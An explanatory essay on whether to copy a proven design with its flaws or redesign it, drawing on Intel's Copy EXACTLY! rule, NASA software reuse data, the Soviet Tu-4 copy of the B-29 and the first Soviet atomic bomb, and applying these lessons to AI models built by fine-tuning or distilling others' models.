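# Copying a proven design with its defects or redesigning it for safety, from reverse-engineered weapons to AI models

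## What it means to copy a design, in engineering and in AI

A developer who wants to match a successful system can copy it, flaws included, or change it to remove the flaws and risk adding new ones. Engineers have faced this choice with aircraft, weapons and safety-critical software. Soviet factories, for example, reproduced the American B-29 bomber in the 1940s. AI developers now face the same choice because one company often builds its model from another's published model. A *wholesale copy* keeps every feature of the original unless a change is unavoidable. A *redesign* deliberately changes a working design, for instance to make it safer.

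### The case for each side

Copying keeps what has already worked, including features whose purpose the copier does not understand. The chipmaker Intel (1998) learned the value of copying in its own factories. Its engineers used to improve a manufacturing process whenever they moved it from the development plant to a new site, introducing newer equipment, adjusted settings and local working methods at the same time. In one generation of chips, a reliability problem then delayed a new factory and a new product by three months, and matching the original plant's yield of good chips took about a year.

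The company responded with a rule it named Copy EXACTLY! A new factory had to reproduce everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends. Engineers could depart from the original only if copying was physically impossible or a change brought an overwhelming competitive advantage. They could adapt to Europe's different mains voltage, but they could not install a pump with fewer bends in its vacuum line, even if it held the same pressure, because nobody could guarantee that it would behave the same way in all conditions and as it aged. The length of an electrode's cooling hose, which most people would not think to check first, had once had a catastrophic effect.

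Exact copying also made faults easier to trace, because the work of finding a cause grows steeply with the number of differences. When a subtle fault appeared in the metal lines of chips made under the rule, the engineers only had to review the few permitted exceptions and look for copying mistakes. They had two possible causes to check, and within a week they found a typing error in a process recipe.

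Intel had advantages that most copiers lack. It owned the original, could measure both plants, and could ask the engineers who had developed the process. A company that copies a competitor's product often has little besides the product to work from.

The first reason to redesign is to remove known flaws. Copying the whole design reproduces them in every unit, and anyone who builds on the copy reproduces them again. A developer who removes a flaw before release has to make the repair only once. After release, the repair has to reach every user, which may be impossible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, developers cannot recall a model once they have released it for anyone to download.

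A high-quality design can still fail when it is copied. In *A Checklist for Software Reuse*, a paper from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Jackson warned that reuse can cause digital systems in nuclear plants to fail even when the software is proven and of high quality. Many of the faults arise from interactions between the old software and new hardware, new operators or other plant systems. Others arise because engineers have not considered everything the software does.

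Much of the disagreement comes down to how well the copier understands the design. Someone who knows both the flaw and everything that depends on the flawed part can remove the flaw fairly safely. A copier who doesn't know the dependencies may cause new problems by fixing it, like an Intel engineer who shortens a hose without knowing what its length affects.

### Inherited, introduced and latent defects

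An *inherited defect* is a flaw in the original that the copy also has. Suppose a family builds a house from a neighbour's plans, and the plans make one stair taller than the rest. People will trip on that stair in both houses.

An *introduced defect* is a flaw that the copier creates by changing the original design. The family wants a wider doorway for a wheelchair, so the builder cuts through a post to make room. The wheelchair now fits, but the floor above begins to sag.

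A *latent defect* does no harm until the conditions of use change. The neighbour's flat roof has stood for thirty years in a mild valley, but a copy built in the mountains collapses in the first heavy snow. The copy inherited the flaw, which thirty years of good service could not have revealed because no heavy snow fell in the valley. If forty families in the mountains had used the same plans, all forty roofs might have collapsed in one night. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several systems fail at once because they share a flaw.

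### What an AI developer can copy

Most current AI models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. During training, the model processes a very large number of examples, and an algorithm rather than a person adjusts the strengths of the connections when the model makes mistakes. Another developer can copy the network's layout, the training procedure, the final connection strengths or the model's answers, and this choice affects which defects are copied too.

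The *architecture* is the layout of the network, meaning its layers, their sizes and their connections, without any learned values. Most leading models use some version of the transformer, which has a mechanism called attention that gives more weight to the most relevant parts of the input. Copying an architecture carries over structural properties, such as how much memory the model needs and how much more computation it needs for longer texts, but no knowledge or learned habits. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI adopted the architecture of its competitor DeepSeek's V3 model for Kimi K2, it still had to train the network itself.

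The *training method* covers the choice and order of the data, the goal that the algorithm optimises, and the later stages that turn a predictor of text into a useful assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to these later stages and to extra computation at the time of use, and less to size alone. A developer who follows someone else's method ends up with new numbers, so the original model's particular mistakes need not reappear, but tendencies that the method itself produces probably will. For example, if the method rewards answers that human raters like, the second model will probably have the same tendency to flatter as the first.

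A network's *weights* are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so copying them copies everything the network has learned, wanted or not. Anyone can download and modify the weights of an *open-weight model*. This is less than full openness because the developer may keep the training data and code private. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* points out that the original developer's decisions then become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model.

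A developer can run downloaded weights unchanged or treat them as a *base model*, the trained model from which another model is made. The usual way to do this is *fine-tuning*, further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In symbols, fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights θ and adjusts them to minimise

−Σ log p_θ(y | x),

where the sum runs over the new examples, x is a prompt, y is the desired answer and p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that answer. Minimising the sum makes the desired answers more likely. Nothing in the formula refers to the parent's flaws, so a flaw that the new examples do not touch may well survive.

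A *fork*, or derivative model, is a model that someone makes by modifying another model's weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who builds on whose models, likewise counts further training, compression or merging of existing weights as derivation, but not reuse of an architecture or code.

Flaws pass from a parent model to its children and not the other way, as Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*. They cite earlier work on adversarial prompts, which are inputs that an attacker optimises to make a model misbehave. In that work, prompts optimised on a base model worked better against its fine-tuned descendants than prompts optimised on unrelated models did. But fine-tuning inevitably alters or erases some of the parent model's knowledge, as Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Attesting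 Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*. A fine-tuned model can therefore lose a defect or a safeguard that its parent had.

A developer without access to a model's weights can still copy its outputs. *Distillation* means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The student can have any architecture and is usually much smaller. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) contrasts fine-tuning, which preserves the base model's internal representations, with distillation, which transfers the mapping from inputs to outputs and leaves the student with different internals. Experiments have found that a student can also pick up a teacher's traits from outputs that seem unrelated to them.

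### Who faces the choice in late 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few organisations can afford that, so most developers start from an existing model. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main platform for sharing models, reported that the platform grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, and that users increasingly publish their own derivatives.

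Most derivatives are built on a few model families. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open models and the forks developers made from them. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 1% of new forks in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. By August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, according to figures quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba's own figure is more than 300,000, and TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* notes the discrepancy. Fortune (2026) described how such a lead can grow as more users produce more derivatives, which attract more users.

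These counts are rough because Lambert and Brand identify a fork's parent from a label on its Hugging Face page and leave out forks with five or fewer downloads. The label is optional, and Ogawa and colleagues note that no mechanism exists to check it. Some developers therefore cannot be sure which model theirs descends from, or which model's defects to look for. Many never weigh copying against redesign. They fine-tune a popular base model for their own task and, by default, keep whatever the fine-tuning doesn't change.

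### An illustrative calculation

Simple arithmetic shows how the risk of redesign grows. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a copier makes k changes, and each has probability p of adding a fault, independently of the others. The chance of at least one fault is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each of ten changes has a 5% chance of causing a fault, the chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Changes can also interfere with one another, and ten changes form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If each pair had a 1% chance of a harmful interaction, the chance of at least one fault would rise to about 62%.

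That sounds like a strong argument for copying, but the original has faults too. Let B be the expected harm from the inherited defects that the changes remove, h the average harm of an introduced fault, q the chance that a given pair interacts badly, and D the cost of the delay. Redesign is worthwhile when

B > h × (kp + q × k(k − 1)/2) + D.

With the numbers above, the bracket comes to 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 expected faults. If the inherited defects would do three times the harm of a typical introduced fault, redesign is better unless the delay does more harm than about two such faults. If they would do only as much harm as one, almost any delay makes copying the better choice. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of k, so the first change adds 0.05 expected faults and the tenth adds 0.14. A change worth making on its own may not be worth making as the tenth, which is a reason to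 keep the list of changes short and start with the worst defects.

*An Analysis of Errors in a Reuse-Oriented Development Environment* (Thomas, Delis and Basili, 1997) compared error rates in reused and new code across seven simulators built at a NASA centre. Components reused unchanged had 1.2 errors per 1,000 statements. Those with less than a quarter of their code changed had 7.4, and those with more than a quarter changed had 14.0, no better than the 13.0 in newly written code. Design mistakes made up about a quarter of the errors in slightly modified components, compared with a sixth in new ones. The researchers attribute this to programmers having to keep in mind both what the old code does and what it should do.

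Programmers did not choose at random which components to modify, and the unchanged ones were smaller and depended on fewer others. Small size alone cannot explain their low error rate, because small components in these projects generally had more defects relative to their length. Having fewer dependencies might explain part of it. The programmers were also adapting code to new missions, which differs from removing a known hazard. Still, the sixfold difference between untouched and lightly edited code is hard to explain by selection alone.

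The formula leaves out a good deal. Faults are rarely independent, since one misunderstanding can spoil several changes at once. Using an average harm h also obscures the difference between a nuisance and a disaster. The formula omits testing, which catches many introduced faults before anyone uses the system. The NASA figures, for example, count errors that the teams found between unit testing and final acceptance. B includes latent defects only if somebody already suspects them, and it covers only one copier's losses, although a flaw in a popular base model may be present in thousands of forks. For a fork of an AI model, even k is unclear, because a single round of fine-tuning can shift billions of weights and no one can list what changed.

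## The Soviet copy of the B-29 bomber

Soviet engineers began copying the American B-29 bomber in June 1945, under orders to reproduce it exactly. They changed so little that historians can list most of the changes. The copy, the Tupolev Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947. It weighed about 1% more than the original, and its engines caught fire, as the B-29's had.

The Boeing B-29 Superfortress was the most advanced bomber of the war, with pressurised cabins, a bombing radar and gun turrets that gunners aimed remotely through analogue computers. The Soviet Union had no comparable bomber. In spring 1945 it had about 32 serviceable four-engined bombers, all of an outdated type, according to *Made in the U.S.S.R*, a history by the museum curator Von Hardesty in Smithsonian magazine.

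The United States turned down several Soviet requests for B-29s. Then, between July and November 1944, three of the bombers made emergency landings near Vladivostok after raids on Japanese targets, and a fourth crashed after its crew bailed out. The Soviet Union was still neutral in the war with Japan, so it interned the aircraft and crews. It later let the airmen leave through Iran but kept the bombers.

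### Tupolev's own bomber

Andrei Tupolev, whom Stalin chose to lead the copying, did not want the job. His bureau was already working on a long-range bomber, Samolet 64 ("Aircraft 64"), which he thought could surpass the B-29 in range and payload. Its planned range was 6,500 km with four tonnes of bombs, according to the Federation of American Scientists page *Tu-4 BULL*. The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, had a range of 5,400 km with three tonnes.

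According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, Tupolev went to see Stalin in the early summer of 1945 with an album of colour drawings of Samolet 64. Stalin talked about the B-29 instead and told him to copy it as fast as possible. On 22 June Stalin launched the copying programme and cancelled Samolet 64.

Comparing the two ranges is unfair because one is a planned figure and the other comes from an aircraft that flew. *Carbon Copy Bomber* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) notes that Samolet 64 was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. Soviet bomber commanders did not expect a design of their own to enter service before the early 1950s, according to *An American in Moscow*, an article from Ingenium, a group of Canadian national museums. Soviet industry would have to learn to make radars and gun computers in either case, but copying the B-29 would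 at least give it a working example of each.

### Why Stalin wanted an exact copy

According to Smithsonian magazine, Stalin expected that allowing one change would lead to a series of others, and every request for a change would slow the work. For example, if a factory makes a pump slightly too heavy, its bracket needs more metal, the extra weight shifts the aircraft's balance, and another team has to move something else to correct it. Moonshot AI later reasoned in much the same way when it kept DeepSeek's architecture for Kimi K2.

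The size of the programme made a cascade more dangerous. About 900 factories and institutes took part, and any two whose parts had to fit together would have had to agree on each departure from the original. If both copied the American sample exactly, their parts should fit without any discussion.

Fear was another reason to copy exactly. The police had arrested Tupolev in 1937 on the absurd charge of selling an aircraft design to Germany, and he had spent years designing aircraft as a prisoner. Stalin now enforced the two-year deadline through Lavrentiy Beria, the secret-police chief who also ran the atomic bomb programme. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Tupolev had two separate motives. He worried that a design change could have cascading effects, and he knew that Beria might take even a harmless change for treason.

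The details copied most strictly help to distinguish these motives. The cascade argument applies to parts that affect other parts, for instance through their weight, size or electrical load, but not to a shade of paint. Fear applies to anything an inspector might notice. Tupolev's team reproduced the interior paint scheme exactly, yet he often departed from the original on critical components that were less obvious. Leonid Kerber, a radio and navigation specialist who worked closely with Tupolev, recalled that engineers needed a high-ranking general's permission to use Soviet-made parachutes, according to Wikipedia (2013). The cascade argument hardly explains that rule, because a parachute barely affects the rest of an aircraft.

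Fear was one reason to copy the B-29 exactly, but there was also an engineering reason. Some suppliers lobbied to use their own products or methods, and some Soviet equipment was better than the American equivalent, but Tupolev insisted on following the Boeing sample. Any one substitution might have been sensible, but several hundred would have amounted to a new, untested aircraft.

### Taking a bomber apart

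Tupolev had three complete B-29s and used each for a different purpose. His engineers dismantled the *General H. H. Arnold Special* in the only hangar at Moscow's Central Airfield that could hold it. They grounded the *Ding Hao!* as a reference, so they could check how a part looked in place after removing the same part from the first aircraft. They kept flying the *Ramp Tramp* to collect performance data and to train crews before the first copy was built. They also took parts from the wreck of a fourth B-29.

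The engineers took the bomber apart in the reverse of the order in which Boeing and its subcontractors had built it. They numbered, measured, weighed and photographed each part, analysed its material, and then assigned the part to a design team, which had to work out how a Soviet factory could make it. They recorded about 105,000 parts, and a thousand draughtsmen produced some 40,000 detailed drawings.

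Tupolev arranged for each ministry supplying parts to name a senior official, often a deputy minister, who had to explain late or badly made parts to Beria. A dispatcher filled out four cards for every part on order, one each for Tupolev, the aviation ministry, the supplying ministry and the factory. An exhibition on two floors of the design bureau showed the state of each major component and the name of the manager responsible for it.

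Having several originals also helped the engineers spot features that might be repairs or accidents, because these would appear on one aircraft and not on the others. But such a difference might also be part of the design, since the aircraft came from different production runs. The engineers therefore had to choose which features to copy, even though their orders were to copy the B-29 exactly. For example, only one of the four aircraft had de-icing boots, the inflatable rubber strips that break ice off the front edge of a wing, and the engineers included them on the Tu-4.

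Tupolev's team also had American flight and maintenance manuals from one of the bombers. These would have helped them operate the aircraft, but such manuals rarely give the reasons a designer chose one part over another. Unlike Intel's engineers, the team could not ask the original designers.

The plant in Kazan finished the first Tu-4 on 28 February 1947. It was already a production aircraft, since the design was supposed to have proved itself in American service. The first 20 aircraft then went through about two years of testing, and most of the defects appeared during those tests or in early service.

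### What the engineers had to change

The metric system caused the first difficulties. The standard skin of the B-29 was 1/16 of an inch (1.5875 mm) thick, and no Soviet mill rolled aluminium to that thickness. Military Review's *The first Soviet strategic bomber Tu-4*, a translated Russian article, reports that aerodynamicists objected to rounding up to 1.6 mm because the extra weight would reduce speed, altitude and range, while the strength specialists would not guarantee the structure if the skin was rounded down to 1.5 mm.

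The article probably simplifies the dispute, because a 1.6 mm sheet is less than 1% heavier than the original. Rounding down to 1.5 mm looks more serious, because the sheet loses 5.5% of its thickness and about 16% of its bending stiffness, which varies with the cube of the thickness.

The engineers calculated the strength each aluminium part needed and chose metric sheet between 0.8 and 1.8 mm thick to suit it. According to Smithsonian magazine, this made the structure stronger in some places. The Soviet authorities also lowered their official strength margins so the team would not have to redesign more of the airframe.

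The wiring posed a similar problem, but the engineers dealt with it differently. Using the next larger Soviet wire size made the electrical system 8–10% heavier, while the next smaller size lost too much voltage. Military Review recounts that the cable makers agreed, after a long debate, to produce the American sizes.

The Soviet engineers also changed some of the bomber's electronics. The American identification friend-or-foe set, which answers a radar signal to show that an aircraft is friendly, was useless for a Soviet bomber, so they fitted a Soviet one. They rejected the shortwave radios in the interned B-29s as outdated and copied a newer American set from bombers that the United States had supplied under its wartime Lend-Lease programme.

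Stalin allowed Tupolev to use Soviet engines and to replace the American 12.7 mm machine guns with Soviet 23 mm cannon. The cannon hit harder and had a longer range, but the engineers had to redesign the turrets to hold them. A gunner could sit as much as 30 m from the guns he controlled, and computers corrected for that distance. The computers probably needed new settings, because the new cannon's shells followed a different path.

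No Soviet factory could make tyres large enough for the landing gear, so the government sent agents abroad to buy them as war surplus.

These changes show that Stalin was partly right. New cannon led to new turrets, and new sheet sizes led to strength calculations throughout the airframe. The effects stayed manageable because the team made few such changes and watched the weight closely. The Tu-4 was roughly 340 kg, or less than 1%, heavier than the B-29, so the engineers did not have to enlarge the wing or strengthen the landing gear.

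### Which defects reappeared

The B-29 was a risky aircraft to copy in 1944. The US Army had rushed it into combat with unreliable propellers and gun systems, and engines that overheated and caught fire. According to Weapons and Warfare, engines on the earliest aircraft lasted only 15 hours.

Ingenium suggests that the Soviet engineers probably did not know that their B-29s still had so many teething problems, though they had some clues. Soviet pilots had flown the aircraft since January 1945, and the *Ramp Tramp* was named for the long periods it spent on the ground for maintenance. The Soviets may have missed the meaning of the name, since one Soviet translation was "Unshaven Vagabond".

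The Tu-4 had several of the same problems as the B-29. Its engines overheated, and its propellers failed or ran out of control. Vladimir Rigmant, director of the Tupolev Museum, joked at a panel discussion that "our engines caught on fire as well as the American ones," CBS News' *Piece By Piece* reported. During one test flight an engine caught fire, and the pilot, A. G. Vasil'chenko, ordered his crew to jump. Nine of the eleven men had jumped by the time the fire went out, and he landed the aircraft safely.

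Other faults more likely originated in Soviet production. The landing gear failed repeatedly, and on one flight it did not extend fully, so the pilot had to land on one main leg. The factories had struggled with the mechanism that moved the gear, which suggests a manufacturing problem. Kerber remembered a flight from Kazan to Moscow on which hot air filled the cabins and nobody could get the air conditioning to work. Soviet aircraft plants had long had trouble with quality control in mass production, especially with complicated machines. A factory can add such defects even when its drawings match the original. The de-icing system also failed, but the cause could just as easily have been the American design as Soviet workmanship.

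Copying may also have introduced distortion in the curved windows of the nose. Plastics were among the hardest materials for Soviet industry to reproduce, and a later development of the Tu-4 had a more conventional windscreen instead of the domed nose. But neither Smithsonian magazine nor Air & Space Forces Magazine mentions such distortion, and designers had other reasons to prefer a conventional windscreen.

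Tupolev's team could copy only what Boeing had built by the autumn of 1944, and had to find later improvements elsewhere or work them out again. Near the end of the war, for example, Wright made the B-29's engine more reliable by replacing its carburettor with direct fuel injection, while the Tu-4 used carburettors. The Tu-4's experimental successor, the Tu-80, had fuel-injected engines, but Soviet engineers had already used fuel injection on a wartime fighter engine and may not have learned it from Wright.

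Some American improvements were in how crews flew the B-29 rather than in its hardware. US crews took until 1945 to master a way of cruising at high altitude that used much less fuel and let the bomber reach its design range, according to Weapons and Warfare. The Soviets could not have learned that technique by measuring parts of an aircraft that had landed in 1944.

### Fires in a different engine

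Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the engines of both the B-29 and the Tu-4 suffered fires in the induction system, the passages that carry air and fuel to the cylinders. These fires are not a clear case of an inherited defect, because the two bombers had different engines. The B-29 had the Wright R-3350, and the Tu-4 had the slightly more powerful ASh-73TK, designed by Arkadiy Shvetsov's bureau.

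The two engines were related more by common ancestry than by direct descent. Shvetsov's bureau had made the nine-cylinder Wright R-1820 under licence before the war. According to Warbirds Resource Group's *Shvetsov ASh-73*, the ASh-73 grew out of a 1938 specification for an engine based on that design, with 18 cylinders in two rows. Wright had started the R-3350, which had the same layout, a year earlier. Shvetsov could therefore have inherited a weakness from the older Wright design without copying anything from the B-29.

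Soviet factories did, however, copy the B-29's carburettors, General Electric turbochargers, magnetos and heat-resistant bearings without change, because Soviet industry lagged far behind in making such equipment, according to Military Review. FAS also lists the turbocharger, magneto and bearings as copied parts. A carburettor mixes fuel with the air on its way to the cylinders, so a fault there could cause induction fires in either the American or the Soviet engine.

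The fires may also have had a cause other than copying. Packing 18 air-cooled cylinders into two rows makes the rear row hard to cool, and turbochargers add heat. A completely original Soviet engine with the same layout and similar technology might have caught fire too.

A comparison with ASh-73 engines on other aircraft, such as some of the old Pe-8 bombers, would help to decide between these causes. If the Pe-8s' engines rarely caught fire, the equipment or installation copied from the B-29 would be the more likely cause. The copied carburettor could well be responsible, but nobody has shown that it caused the fires. Replacing the main engine block was certainly not enough to prevent them. Shvetsov's engineers eventually cured the overheating through a series of refinements.

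### The repair patch and the evidence for it

The best-known story about the Tu-4 is that its builders copied even the damage on the original. In some versions they drilled a stray hole in the wing because a Boeing worker had drilled one there by mistake, and in others they reproduced a bullet hole or a repair patch.

Wikipedia rejects the story about the hole because the engineers had three complete aircraft and a wreck, which were very unlikely to all have a hole in the same place. This is a good argument against the hole having been copied by accident, since anyone in doubt could have looked at the *Ding Hao!*, but it doesn't rule out a deliberate copy.

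When Hardesty interviewed Kerber in 1991, Kerber said that the stories of deliberate copying were partly true and that Westerners misunderstood the reason. He said the engineers copied trivial details so that Beria's police could not accuse them of disobeying Stalin. According to Smithsonian magazine, the team did copy the paint and a patch on the fuselage, but the tales of copied battle damage are exaggerated.

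The magazine seems to place the patch on the *Ramp Tramp*, although the engineers had dismantled and measured the *General H. H. Arnold Special*. If the patch was on the *Ramp Tramp*, somebody must have added it to the drawings on purpose. That would fit Kerber's explanation, but the story may also have changed in the retelling. A production drawing or an early Tu-4 with the patch would prove that it was copied, but the magazine cites neither. The story of the patch is therefore plausible but unproven, and the story of the stray hole is improbable.

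Much of the wider history has the same weakness. Smithsonian magazine acknowledges that what is known about how the Tu-4 was built comes largely from Kerber. He was there, and his biography of Tupolev first circulated uncensored in the underground press of the early 1970s. But he wrote decades after the events and was a loyal colleague of Tupolev, whom he portrays as shrewd and brave. Later writers often repeat him, so their agreement adds little evidence.

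His memoir is more reliable on what happened in the workshops than on what Stalin was thinking. He could see the parts and the deadlines himself, and other evidence supports his account of the work. CBS News reported that Hardesty's research also drew on newly declassified documents and other interviews, and Rigmant confirmed the engine fires. The cascade argument is harder to trace to Stalin. It makes good engineering sense whoever first made it, but it would also have given Tupolev's colleagues a respectable reason to obey an order they were afraid to question.

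### What the copy achieved

When three Tu-4s flew over an air show near Moscow on 3 August 1947, Western observers took them for the interned B-29s. Then a fourth aircraft appeared, a passenger version called the Tu-70, and they realised that the Soviet Union was building its own. The Tu-70, which used parts from the dismantled bomber, had first flown six months before the Tu-4.

The usual figure for total production is 847 aircraft, but it may be too low. Nuclear Companion's *tupolev tu 4 production* also gives a count of 1,296, which the Russian writer Nikolay Yakubovich compiled from a state economic archive. The Kazan plant reported 644, and an estimate for the Kuibyshev plant is 480, which makes 1,124 from these two plants alone. Duffy and Kandalov (1996) warn in *Tupolev* that their production data are far from complete, even though Kandalov had worked with the Tupolev bureau for more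 than 50 years.

The industrial gain from the Tu-4 is easier to establish than the number of aircraft built. To make the bomber, Soviet factories had to master new alloys, plastics, radar, pressurised cabins and a gun-control system that Western observers had thought beyond their ability. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes this modernisation as more important than anything the bomber did in service. The Soviet space programme later adopted Tupolev's way of managing suppliers. An original bomber might have forced the same modernisation, but the factories would have had no working examples of the equipment to copy.

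The Tu-4 lacked the range to be an effective weapon against the United States. It could fly 5,400 km with three tonnes of bombs and 3,580 km with nine tonnes, so crews could have reached Chicago or New York only on a one-way flight. Engineers developed an aerial refuelling system but fitted it to few aircraft.

The limited range came from the original design, and it resembles a latent defect. The B-29's range was adequate for the United States, which had bases within reach of Japan. The Soviet Union had no bases at a similar distance from American cities, and even a perfect copy could not have made up for that. Samolet 64 would not have solved the problem either, because its planned range was only about 1,100 km longer, still much too short for a return flight.

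The copy was also soon outdated. Tu-4 units became fully operational in 1949, and the air force began to replace the aircraft with the jet-powered Tu-16 in 1954. By then fighters had shot down American B-29s over Korea, which showed how vulnerable piston-engined bombers had become. Copying had saved perhaps a few years, and those years made up much of the Tu-4's useful life as a front-line bomber.

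Once Tupolev's bureau had its copy, the Tu-4, in production, it began to redesign the aircraft. The Tu-80 had a new nose, fuel-injected engines and gun-sighting blisters set partly into the fuselage to reduce drag, but the bureau built only one. The larger Tu-85, which flew in 1951, had about twice the Tu-4's range. It also remained a prototype because the government chose the turboprop Tu-95 instead, which entered service in 1956 and finally gave the Soviet Union a bomber with intercontinental range.

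## The Soviet atomic bomb and the copied Sidewinder missile

The Soviet atomic programme, like the Tu-4 bomber, began with an American design. Its first device, RDS-1, followed the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. It exploded on 29 August 1949 with the force of about 22 kilotons of TNT. On 24 September 1951 the laboratory that developed it tested RDS-2, an improved design of its own, which yielded about 38 kilotons. Also in 1951, a Tu-4 dropped a Soviet atomic bomb in a test. Between then and 1960, another Soviet team copied the Sidewinder, an American missile that fighters fire at other aircraft.

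Tupolev's engineers had three complete bombers to measure, but the Soviet physicists had no American bomb to take apart and worked from a description. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born communist and a physicist at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, passed the laboratory's plutonium bomb design to Soviet intelligence in 1945. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) recounts that he refused the money Soviet officers offered him. A description leaves out accidents of manufacture, such as a stray hole or a repair patch, so the physicists could not have copied them, but it can also be incomplete or false.

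### Who chose to copy

According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The Soviet Nuclear Weapons Program* (1997), the first Soviet device was an exact copy of the American design because Beria, the head of the project, insisted on it. But Yuli Khariton, the bomb's chief designer, told the historian David Holloway that he and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, had chosen the American design themselves because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Holloway repeated this in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* and added that the bomb was probably not an exact copy, since perfect copying costs more. According to TheArticle's *Stalin’s bomb*, Kurchatov preferred a Soviet design and assured Stalin that it would be cheaper. Stalin replied that money was no problem, and they settled on the copy as the fastest option.

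Khariton had no wish to flatter Beria, whom he called evil personified in a passage the Nuclear Museum quotes. But he may still have preferred to remember copying the American bomb as a choice rather than an order.

The accounts conflict less if they refer to different periods. A decree of 21 June 1946 (Soviet Council of Ministers, 1946) already ordered a plutonium bomb, which archivists identify as the counterpart of the American one. Soviet designers had ideas for a more efficient bomb but began experiments on it only in the spring of 1948, so Beria could not have rejected a finished, better design in 1946. He could have done something similar later, and the Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that he kept certain improvements out of the first bomb. Probably the scientists accepted the copy at the start, and Beria held them to it once they had something better to offer.

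Fear also mattered. Veterans of the project said Beria had listed the penalty each leading participant would suffer if the test failed, with execution for the most senior. Shamberg repeats the story. Holloway doubts it because nobody has found the list, but thinks it shows how the scientists saw their position.

Even without the threats, copying was a reasonable choice for a first test. The American design was heavy, but the device stood on a tower, so its weight did not matter. Plutonium was also scarce. By the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had 19 kg of it, while American reactors had produced about 950 kg, according to Chernyshev (2025), who works at the laboratory that built the bomb. A failed test would have used up much of the Soviet supply. The cause of a failure would also have been easier to trace in a copy, as faults later were in Intel's factories, because with a new design scientists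 would have had to question the physics as well.

Khariton gave a political reason for copying the American design. "Our first atomic bomb was a replica of the American," he told a Russian newspaper in 1992, and he considered any other course at that time unacceptable. A country with the bomb could dictate terms, so it was more useful to have a heavy bomb in 1949 than to wait until 1951 for a lighter one.

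### Checking a stolen design

The recipients did not trust what the spies sent them. In 1941 Beria suspected that reports from Soviet agents in Britain were a trap because they were too good. Kurchatov worried that someone had fabricated the later material to mislead Soviet scientists. The designers therefore had to confirm the American scheme with their own calculations and experiments before relying on it. They also had to work out the parts of the bomb that the intelligence did not cover. Chernyshev reports that they set off more than 100 tonnes of conventional explosives during this work.

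Secrecy added to the work. Only Kurchatov received all the intelligence, and with special permission he passed parts of it to Khariton and a few others. Everyone else believed they were designing a Soviet bomb. When Kurchatov steered them towards the right answer, they credited his scientific intuition. He could not tell them that an answer was already known to work, so they had to derive it themselves. Many learned only in the 1990s that they had been following an American design.

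Copying the bomb this way was slow, but the designers had to justify each choice from their own results, so they learned which features mattered and which they could change. A Tu-4 engineer, by contrast, could reproduce a bracket without knowing why Boeing had shaped it that way.

The original plan called for a test in 1947. A decree of June 1946 set the deadline at 1 January 1948, and a decree of February 1948 moved it to 1 March 1949, citing the novelty of the work and unforeseen difficulties. The team missed that date too and tested the bomb almost 20 months after the deadline set in 1946. Chernyshev notes that no one was harshly punished when the first dates slipped. American officials, who had expected to keep their monopoly for years longer, thought the Soviet Union had been astonishingly quick.

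Much of the delay came from making the nuclear material, which a copied design could not provide. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would find enough uranium, and most of its early supply eventually came from mines in Eastern Europe. The first plutonium-producing reactor then broke down. Holloway recalled that engineers had to close it for a year, which seems too long, because only 14 months passed between its start in June 1948 and the completion of the bomb's plutonium parts in August 1949. The designers had solved their last problems by January 1949 and spent the seven months before the factory delivered those parts on further tests.

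Copying the American design gave the Soviet builders a standard for judging their bomb. Minutes after it exploded, Beria asked the physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov, whom the Americans had invited to watch their 1946 Pacific tests, whether the explosion looked the same. Meshcheryakov's answer satisfied him, though large explosions look much alike from several kilometres away. The measured yield is better evidence that the copy performed like the original. Chernyshev gives 22 kilotons for the Soviet bomb and 21 for the one dropped on Nagasaki.

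### Half the weight and twice the power

Khariton and the physicist Yuri Smirnov later compared the first two Soviet bombs and wrote that the Soviet design weighed little more than half as much as the copy and was twice as powerful. The comparison still circulates, and Shamberg quotes it without checking it.

The ratio of the yields is 38 to 22, or about 1.7. The weights fit less well. Wikipedia's *RDS-2* gives the second bomb's weight as about 3,200 kg, and Shamberg himself mentions a series of five that weighed three tonnes each. The second bomb would be nearly half as heavy as RDS-1 only if RDS-1 weighed about six tonnes. The Nagasaki bomb weighed about 4.7 tonnes, and a close copy is unlikely to have been much heavier. If RDS-1 weighed the same, the second bomb was about a third lighter.

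| | RDS-1 (1949) | RDS-2 (1951) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 22 kt | 38 kt | 1.7 |
| Weight | about 4.7 t, if equal to the Nagasaki bomb | 3.2 t | 0.68 |
| Yield per tonne | 4.7 kt | 11.9 kt | 2.5 |

Khariton and Smirnov's figures imply that yield per tonne rose almost fourfold, while these figures suggest it rose two and a half times, still a large improvement for a second attempt. The two men may have compared the explosive charges without their casings, which would change the ratio.

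The copy inherited the original's excessive weight, which would have mattered as soon as an aircraft had to carry the bomb. It may also have inherited a risk of going off too early and exploding weakly. According to Wikipedia, the designers of RDS-2 also reduced this risk, which suggests that they saw it as a weakness of the first design.

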